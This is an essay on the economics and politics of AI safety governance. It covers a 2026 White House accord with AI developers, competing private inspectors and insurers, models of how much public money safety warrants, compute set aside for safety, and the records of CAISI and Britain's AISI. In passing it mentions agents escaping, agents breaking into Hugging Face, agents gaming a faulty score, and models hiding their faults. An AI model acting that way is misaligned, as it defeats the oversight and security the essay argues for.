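On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for outside inspection but does not involve licences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to ensure that problems get fixed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert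 and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. A developer could hire the most lenient auditor it can find and still keep its promise. The White House later set a deadline for hiring auditors, but this does not ensure that the auditors will be strict.

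The accord was still a change of policy. Some Trump administration officials had distrusted the leading outside testers because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The accord also says that Congress may later turn its terms into law.

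The table shows how each arrangement would affect a developer that skips the $100,000 safeguard and someone who loses $500 to the gang.

| Arrangement | The careless developer | The victim |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Must satisfy an inspector, which may insist on the safeguard | Can sue as before, unless the law also protects inspected developers |
| Ball's scheme | Can stay out and remain liable | Can sue a developer that stayed out, but not one that joined |
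| Ohio's bill | Can stay out and remain liable | Can sue, but has to overcome a presumption in favour of a verified developer |
| California's SB 813 | Can decline an audit | Can sue; the court may take an audit into account |
| White House accord | Faces no penalty | Can sue as before |

Only the regulatory market puts much pressure on a developer that does not fear lawsuits. The other approaches rely mainly on the developer's concern for its reputation or on victims being able to find out which model the gang used.

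### How have licensed inspectors performed elsewhere?

Hadfield and Freedman use FINRA as a precedent. FINRA supervises thousands of brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight, which shows that a private body can enforce rules for the state on a large scale. But brokers cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, so FINRA is a precedent for delegating enforcement to a private body, not for letting private regulators compete. Two layers of oversight can also miss the same problem. Both the SEC and the private body that became FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's firm for years without discovering his fraud.

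Underwriters Laboratories is a more encouraging case of competition. It began testing electrical goods in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for its tests. American law does not generally require its mark, but many local building codes call for an approved product, and many shops and insurers expect one. Since the 1980s the federal workplace safety agency has recognised competing laboratories.

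The competition has not made approval worthless, probably because bad work is fairly easy to detect. A second laboratory can test the same toaster cheaply, and if thousands of toasters are faulty, some will soon catch fire. The insurers who first paid for the tests also lost money when buildings burned, so they wanted the tests to be strict.

Credit rating agencies had much worse incentives, because the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. From 1975 the SEC used the ratings of a few recognised agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, and other regulators came to rely on them too. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Congress passed a law in 2006 to strengthen the SEC's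 oversight of the agencies, but it barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

An AI inspection system could easily repeat the rating agencies' problem. The state would give an inspector's approval legal value, developers would choose and pay the inspector, and nobody in government would check whether the approvals were accurate. Under SB 813, California's inspectors may take payment from the companies they assess, though the payment can't depend on the result. That rule would not have stopped the problem at the rating agencies, because a bank that disliked a rating could give its next deal to a different agency.

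### The race to the laxest inspector

Suppose two inspectors charge the same fee, but one requires $30 million of safeguards and the other accepts $5 million. A developer saves $25 million by choosing the lenient inspector, so it will do so unless it expects that choice to cost it at least as much. If losing its approval would cost the developer $500 million in sales, the lenient choice must carry at least a 5% chance of that loss to deter it.

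The inspectors have reasons to give in as well. If three inspectors share six developers, each has two clients on average, and an inspector that refuses to pass a client may lose half its income. Concern for their reputation restrains them somewhat. Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, a fraudulent energy company. But the firm collapsed only after Enron's shareholders had lost their money.

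Hadfield and Clark's main defence is that the government monitors outcomes and withdraws the licences of bad inspectors. This should work for common harms. If one inspector's clients cause 200 break-ins a year and another's cause 20 for the same amount of work, officials will soon notice.

Private inspection fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict inspector keeps the annual risk of a disaster among its clients at one in a thousand, and a lenient one lets it rise to one in a hundred. After ten years the strict inspector has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the lenient one still has a 90% chance. The government would probably see no difference between them until a disaster happened.

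For these risks, officials need enough expertise to judge the inspectors' methods, and they need to repeat some of the inspections. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build, so officials can't rely on a plausible plan in a licence application.

California's laws add some useful protections. According to GovBuddy, the state has to consider ending an inspector's designation for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Mondaq reports that auditors may not review their own earlier work, and that anyone who was responsible for an audit's subject at the company within the past year may not work on that audit. These rules deal with corrupt or compromised inspectors, but an honest inspector who wants to be hired again still has a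 reason to be lenient.

A better defence is to stop developers from choosing their own inspectors. The Gujarat experiment did this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them. But a regulatory market relies on developers' choices to reward inspectors who find cheaper methods, and that reward disappears if an agency assigns the inspectors.

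Inspectors could compete on accuracy instead. An agency could repeat a sample of inspections and send more developers to the inspectors whose findings it confirmed, so a lenient inspector would lose work. Developers could still choose their own inspectors for common harms, where it soon becomes clear from the outcome if an inspector is bad, but the agency should choose the inspectors for catastrophic risks.

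### When could insurers do it instead?

Unlike an inspector on a fixed fee, an insurer has a direct financial interest in preventing accidents. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and a $5 million safeguard would cut the annual chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year, so the insurer could require it or offer a large discount for it.

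Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers make an industry safer only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness, and their record is mixed. Some have audited companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

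Trout thinks insurers can add the most where companies risk catastrophic accidents that would harm people other than their customers. Customers and the threat of lawsuits don't restrain companies enough in those cases, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He sees much less benefit in insuring routine product failures, so his proposed compulsory insurance would exclude them.

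A developer could not meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because it would then be policing itself. Compulsory insurance would give the insurer much of the power of a licensing body, since a developer that could not get cover could not legally operate.

Hadfield and Clark want several inspectors to compete, whereas Trout prefers a single insurer. Competing insurers might cut premiums and ask few questions to win business. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut it, but developers could not switch to another if it misjudged a risk or made unreasonable demands.

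An insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. If the worst accident could do $10 trillion of damage and the policy pays $1 billion, the insurer bears one ten-thousandth of the loss. It may have good incentives to prevent accidents that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the government still has to set the precautions against much larger ones.

Insurers also need somebody to be liable. Trout finds that insurance works best when the developer is liable regardless of fault, or is the only party liable. Ball's safe harbour would remove claims for customers' misuse, so insurers would lose their reason to look for that misuse. A legislature that adopted both ideas could rely on insurers to watch for escaped agents, but it would need licensed inspectors or public officials to check the safeguards against criminals.

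## How much public money does AI safety warrant, and how should it be spent?

Inspectors and insurers can push developers to use existing safeguards. But developers will pay for only part of the research that might produce better ones, since rivals can copy published results for free. A government that wants more research has to decide how much to buy. Under Samuelson's rule, it should stop when another dollar buys only a dollar of benefit. A few economists have tried to find that point for spending to prevent human extinction, the worst danger people attribute to AI.

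### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

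In the model, people face a single risk of extinction about ten years from now and choose how much to spend on reducing it until then. The best amount satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where:

- s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, so the left side compares that spending with everything people consume.
- η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
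- δ is the probability of extinction.
- V is the value of the rest of a person's life, as a multiple of a year's consumption.

In a rough example, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1%. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million gives a V of about 180. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8% of GDP.

This treats η and δ as fixed, although both change as spending rises. The full model starts with a 1% risk and assumes that half of it can't be removed at any level of spending, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. These figures leave out future generations, and including as many future people as are alive now raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

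Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the initial risk ranging from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in 33%.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model this happens, approximately, when

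ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is how many years of GDP people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of the removable risk, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

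### A problem with the units

These answers look much too high under the model's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American about $85,000. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. Even the first $850 per person buys a reduction worth only about $350.

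The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures income over ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. This overstates the value of safety relative to its cost tenfold. In consistent units, the rough case gives 0.18% of GDP a year instead of 1.8%, and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The same correction would lower the average of 8.1% and increase the number of simulations in which spending nothing is best.

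The case for large spending then depends on a larger risk. In consistent units, the warranted spending is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. But these estimates are opinions about an event that has never happened, and someone who thinks the risk is 1% needs a different argument for large spending.

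### From a model to a budget

Even with the right units and the right risk, the formula would not produce a government budget. The model has one representative person who decides for everybody, so spending by a tax-funded laboratory and spending by a private company count the same. The sacrifice also need not be money for research. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was output that people never produced, and hardly any of it went to a research agency. Growth that a country lost by slowing AI development would count as spending in the same sense.

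In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister and economist Andrew Leigh said that a society can restrain dangerous capabilities or build up its defences against them. He said governments may do too little of either because each can hope that another country will pay, and because the future people with most at stake cannot vote.

The model also assumes that useful projects exist on an enormous scale. One percent of American GDP, about $290 billion a year, would pay for 290,000 researchers if each cost $1 million a year, including computing. That is many times the number of people who now work on AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid AI catastrophe, even on the low risk estimates of the AI pioneer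 Yann LeCun. That figure has a similar limitation, because it is for removing the risk completely and nobody knows how to do that, whatever the budget.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work from a list of projects instead. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They judge that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more, saving 181,500 American lives on average. They put the benefit at $646 billion, using a low value of $7 million per life and a high annual discount rate of 7%. Most of the money would go on biological threats. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, or $1 billion a year.

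By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. In Jones's baseline, the same sum lowers it by only about one in 800,000, because he assumes the first projects are hardly more productive than the thousandth. That seems too pessimistic for a young field, where funders can start with the cheapest and most promising work. I find Shulman and Thornley's approach more useful for setting a budget, since officials can assess a proposed project much more easily than they can estimate ξ.

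### What governments and developers spend now

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million, and reports that Britain's AISI gets almost six times as much. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports a ratio of eight to one but counts only the $10 million. Both reports therefore imply that AISI gets $80 million to $90 million. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends about 40 times as much on AISI as the United States does on CAISI.

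Both bodies mainly test models. AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research, with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. American money for such research is harder to total because it is spread across science agencies. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the 2026 budget deal gave $55 million to AI research at CAISI's parent agency, including CAISI's own $10 million. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the National Science Foundation got $8.8 billion for all of science. The foundation's $20 million of AI safety grants, announced in 2023, would be about 0.2% of that.

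Larger sums pledged for AI may have nothing to do with safety. For example, the $5 billion reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) is for using AI in science.

Philanthropists have often spent more than governments on safety research. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical work in a single round of grants.

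Developers probably spend more than all of them. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, and at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers. If the rest went to research and the 6% was typical, Anthropic spent roughly $240 million on safety computing in three months, more than twice what CAISI and AISI together get in a year. The true figure could be lower, because some of the rest served free users, or higher, because Anthropic counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work.

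The table compares CAISI's funding with several larger amounts, taking American GDP as $29 trillion.

| Annual spending | Amount | Share of US GDP | Multiple of CAISI's funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $15 million | 0.00005% | 1 |
| CAISI under a House proposal | $100 million | 0.0003% | 7 |
| AI share of the catastrophe package | $1 billion | 0.003% | 67 |
| Rough case, in consistent units | $52 billion | 0.18% | 3,500 |
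| Rough case, as published | $520 billion | 1.8% | 35,000 |
| Average of the simulations, as published | $2.3 trillion | 8.1% | 160,000 |
| Baseline, as published | $4.6 trillion | 15.8% | 310,000 |

CAISI is only part of federal spending on AI safety, so the multiples somewhat exaggerate the gap. Even so, the United States could increase its spending many times over before the disputes about extinction models mattered. Several hundred million dollars a year, rising towards $1 billion if the early projects do well, would be a defensible target. Increasing spending gradually would also give the government time to find people who can do the work.

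Congress is moving more slowly than that. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year, but his bill authorises only $20 million because a House rule caps the amount for such bills. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and it had not passed any of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

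### Six ways to pay for safety

A government can hire researchers, give grants, offer prizes or provide computing power. It can also tax AI chips or require developers to devote part of their computing power to safety.

| Instrument | Who chooses the work | Who pays | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house research | Officials | Taxpayers | Work that needs secrets or independence | Companies pay staff far more |
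| Grants | Funders, from researchers' proposals | Taxpayers | Open questions with many possible approaches | Funders must pick winners before seeing results |
| Prizes | Researchers | Taxpayers, if somebody succeeds | Goals that a judge can check | Entrants have to finance their own work |
| Public computing | Researchers, within limits set by officials | Taxpayers | University experiments on large models | Chips are costly and soon out of date |
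| Tax on chips | Whoever spends the revenue | Chip buyers and their customers | Raising steady money from the AI industry | Makes harmless and protective uses dearer too |
| Compulsory safety share | Developers | Developers and their customers | Research on unreleased models | Developers can relabel other work as safety |

Prizes appeal to governments because they pay only if someone succeeds. Suppose a government offers $50 million for a method that keeps AI agents inside a test network. A laboratory with a one-in-five chance of winning would receive $10 million on average, so it will spend no more than that. A university team with a better idea may be unable to raise even $1 million in advance. Grants solve that problem and also suit questions for which nobody can yet write prize rules, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

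Public bodies are furthest behind in computing. CAISI's entire funding for 2026 would have covered Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for about six hours. A university that can afford to run only small models cannot study how large ones fail, and a grant that covers only salaries does not solve this problem. A shared public computing centre would help, though its managers would have to check that users were not simply training more capable models at public expense.

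Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% tax on $100 billion of chip sales would raise $1 billion. Few companies make advanced chips, so the tax would be as easy to collect as the lighthouse tolls were. It would charge the industry that creates the risk, and would not depend on Congress appropriating new money every year. The tax would fall on hospitals and safety researchers as well as frontier developers, but at 1% this is a modest drawback. I would prefer it to general taxation for funding grants and public computing.

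### Who should give up the computing?

Several people have proposed requiring AI companies to spend a set share of their resources on safety, which would need no public budget. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have asked companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

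A developer with a fixed amount of computing can do more safety research only by doing less of something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the computing should come from serving customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. His hypothetical developer starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from being able to automate coding to outperforming the best human experts. In this scenario, advancing at full speed carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

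The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. In the model, danger rises as AI becomes more capable, while safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator may take away computing worth 11.5% of the services customers would have received over the 18 months.

If the regulator raises the share of computing used for safety to 14.8% throughout, taking all the extra computing from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it concentrates the safety work early, the chance falls to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less because the developer has fewer computers and weaker models to offer them at that stage. The best such plan starts by devoting more than a third of all computing to safety and returns to 5% by the time the AI is halfway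 to its final capability.

The same plan lowers a 25% risk to 14%. Both results represent the same improvement. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger added up over the whole period. A 75% risk means an H of 1.39, and a 51% risk means 0.71. The plan therefore removes a little under half of the accumulated danger, whichever risk one starts with.

Whether customers alone should give up computing depends on how much they could use once the final AI exists and capability research stops. If they could use the computers this frees, slowing the research would make them wait for a large benefit, so taking computing from them now does less harm. If the freed computers would stand idle, delay would harm customers little, and capability research should give up some computing too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers could use about 64% of all computing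 after the research stops.

The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of the computing, because taking a percentage point from a larger share slows progress less. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety work there should come out of capability research. That is plausible, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

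The fall from 75% to 51% depends heavily on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. He set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and he acknowledges that this makes the research productive. The model also has only one developer, no prices, and no danger after the 18 months unless he adds it. The case for doing safety work early is more convincing than any of the percentages because it depends only on the assumption that knowledge lasts.

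A minimum share of computing for safety would be difficult to enforce. Anthropic plans and assesses its computing as a single pool, and its 6% figure relies on staff labelling one week's work as best they could. The White House accord does not require any amount of computing for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. A government should make that kind of reporting compulsory before it sets a minimum share, because a 20% rule would have little effect while developers decide what counts as safety.

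### Would public money add anything?

Public money may replace private money. If a government spends $100 million on research and developers cut their own spending by $40 million in response, total research spending rises by only $60 million, and taxpayers have in effect given the other $40 million to the companies. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), by the economists David, Hall and Toole, found that about a third of the studies it reviewed reported such replacement.

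Public funding can also raise salaries without producing more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much American government research spending had raised scientists' pay instead, because the number of scientists changes slowly. AI safety is especially exposed to this problem. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that CAISI struggles to recruit people who could earn much more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. If a new public laboratory hires ten researchers away from Anthropic, their work becomes independent of the industry, but the total number of safety researchers stays the same. Training new researchers and giving existing ones more computing power would do more to increase the amount of safety research.

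A more troubling objection is that safety research may speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of customers. Gan modeled a regulator that fixes the computing shares before knowing how safety research will turn out. When safety work did not advance capabilities, the risk of catastrophe was at most 0.15 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could have achieved with the same kind of rule. When it did, the gap was as large as 5.9 points. In Gan's model, knowing whether safety work had this side effect was more useful than knowing how productive it was.

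The two objections often apply to the same projects. Developers have the most reason to fund research that makes a model more useful as well as safer, and that research is also the most likely to accelerate AI. A public funder can ask each applicant whether a developer would pay for the work to improve its products. If so, the money should probably go elsewhere, such as to independent tests, ways of detecting deception, or defences for software that AI companies do not own. A funder who follows this rule will sometimes exclude good research. For example, a method for controlling AI agents might be valuable enough to fund even though it also helps developers sell them.

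### When AI agents do the research

The shortage of researchers may matter less if AI can do their work. Soni reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and that about 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Safety work used 12% of the computing for research carried out by AI, twice its share of all research computing. Gan, an economist, directed Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper and write the simulation code.

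Agents are likely to help most with failures that people already know how to measure, because an agent can try hundreds of methods against a reliable score and keep the best. It has no such score for a danger that nobody has learned to detect, and if the score is faulty, it may find a method that improves the score without making the model safer. Success with measurable failures would therefore be weak evidence that agents could make safe a frontier model that hides its faults well.

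People will still have to decide what to measure and check the answers. If that takes a fifth of the work on a project, making everything else a hundred times faster speeds up the whole project less than fivefold. That would still be a large gain, and it would raise ξ, the amount of safety that money can buy. In Jones's baseline, with the units corrected, spending becomes worthwhile once a year's GDP would remove about 80% of the removable risk instead of half.

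Automation should change what governments buy. Salaries would take a smaller part of the budget and computing a larger one, so a big increase in funding would be easier to use well. Good tests would become more valuable and prizes more practical, because each would give thousands of agents a problem to work on. But the best research agents run on models owned by AI developers. A public laboratory that relied on them would be buying its safety research from the companies it is supposed to check, and an agent might overlook faults it shares with the model being studied. The laboratory should use models from several developers and keep enough human experts to repeat the most important results.

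## How well have governments performed these tasks so far?

Public laboratories and regulators help only if governments run them well, and economists have long studied why governments often don't. They call harm or waste caused by the incentives and limits of public bodies "government failure", by analogy with market failure.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because they can use the state's power to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Each airline gained a lot from having fewer rivals, while each passenger lost only a few dollars a flight, so the airlines watched the board closely and the passengers did not. This problem, which economists call capture,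 could occur in AI if a licence cost $50 million to obtain, since the largest developers could afford it and most start-ups could not.

People also blame officials for visible harms, but rarely for preventing benefits. Suppose an agency must decide whether to allow a model that has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and that will otherwise speed up medical research enough to save 50. Approval would lead to 10 deaths on average and save about 50 lives. But a nervous official will refuse, because the public would know who had approved the model if a disaster followed, but could not identify the 50 patients who died because the agency refused it.

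Politicians tend to have little electoral incentive to spend public money on prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Politicians who fund research that prevents break-ins face a similar difficulty, because they can't show voters the break-ins that didn't happen.

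| Failure | Effect on enforcement | Effect on public goods |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by interest groups | Rules keep out rivals or spare favoured companies | Grants go to well-connected applicants |
| Blame for visible harm | Officials forbid too much, especially after a scare | Funders avoid projects that might fail |
| No credit for prevention | Too few inspectors | Too little research and testing |
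| Political control | Leaders punish opponents and protect friends | Leaders suppress awkward findings |

Political control threatens both enforcement and public goods. Capture and excessive caution do more damage to enforcement, because everyone must obey a bad ban, whereas a badly chosen research grant wastes money but leaves everyone free to do better work. Underfunding does more damage to public goods, because a research programme needs new money every year, while a regulator can make companies pay for their own precautions.

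### Are governments poor stewards of AI risk?

In 2024 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that people who fear AI should not want governments to control it. Most people who would suffer from a global catastrophe live in other countries or have not been born, so they cannot vote in the next election. Governments already leave debts to later generations and subsidise fossil fuels, and Tabarrok expected them to treat AI the same way.

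He also thought governments would exempt their own most dangerous projects from regulation. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while they raced one another to build nuclear weapons. Regulation of AI companies might likewise leave armies free to develop autonomous weapons and the police free to expand surveillance.

Even a successful campaign for AI safety could produce the wrong laws. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, senators asked about royalties for musicians and local news. One quoted his warning about the survival of humanity and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs. Tabarrok also cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that environmentalists won in the 1970s. He argues that it now holds back clean energy because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack.

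One reader replied that Tabarrok was treating government involvement as if it varied only in amount. A state could regulate companies lightly and still spend heavily on military AI, so leaving companies alone would not prevent an arms race. Because armies take much of their AI from commercial research, slowing the companies would also slow military AI. The same reader pointed out that a member of President Biden's cabinet had chosen Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his concern about losing control of AI, for a senior post at what is now CAISI.

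Tabarrok's argument is strongest against giving governments control of AI development, and weaker against particular duties, such as reporting an escaped agent, that would be hard to use to benefit an interest group. The European Union now enforces rules that cover loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. His claim two years earlier, that no government would seriously consider regulating AI systems that act against human interests, is therefore no longer true.

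Ball opposes a single federal AI regulator partly because AI threatens the income of many professions, and all of them could lobby an agency that can withhold licences. Coyne worries that protective powers spread beyond the purpose that justified them. He and the economist Abigail Hall have described how Americans developed surveillance methods to control people abroad and later used them at home. An agency that learns to monitor AI users for signs of terrorism would have the staff and equipment to monitor them for other reasons.

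### The United States: restrictions without published findings

CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements that date from the Biden administration. Transformer reports that neither the federal government nor the AI companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings, even though it is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since then, according to the Associated Press.

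In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted model assessments to give more weight to security. Some colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House memo on national security, published around the same time, left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

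Officials stopped the reports altogether. There can be good reasons to withhold details that would help criminals, such as exactly how a model breaks into computers, but they don't justify withholding whole reports. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November CAISI still was not publishing them.

CAISI also had little influence over the government's most forceful action on AI safety, the Commerce Department's decision in June to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. CAISI had just as little influence when the administration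 delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Because the government published no findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the Anthropic models were too dangerous to export or whether officials panicked. They also cannot rule out that the administration's quarrel with the company affected the decision. Coyne worries about cases like this. Congress created export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries, but here they led a company to withdraw a commercial service from everyone, including Americans.

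In August the White House finished a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework met the deadline set in the June order and came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The government had earlier forced restrictions on two models, but because developers may decline the tests, it relies on their goodwill for evidence.

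In October President Trump announced the SI Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on subjects including AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the potential harm of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its charter reportedly also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a law would address the problem Australia discovered after the Medicare breach.

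Democrats objected that Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", is no substitute for enforceable rules. When Trump announced it, the White House had released nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the September accord with AI companies, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. By December, the task force had set the deadline for developers to hire auditors.

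Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but when a politician receives a report privately, nobody else can check whether he followed it. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Car buyers can use those results even if regulators do nothing.

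The American record fits the theories of underfunding and political control better than Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, while Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. A large developer may want a competent public tester because it fears arbitrary political decisions more than testing, or because it expects to shape the tests. By November, CAISI's officials had lost control of their own findings, but the industry had not captured CAISI.

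### Britain: influence without legal power

AISI cannot fine a developer or delay a release either. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and, according to Transformer, none that CAISI found.

AISI has much more money and more than three times as many staff. The government has since announced another £120 million for it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Its findings can also reach officials who do have legal powers, because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

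Developers have good reasons to cooperate with AISI. They get free advice from skilled attackers and can tell customers that a respected public body has examined their models. They also risk little, because AISI cannot punish them for what its testers find.

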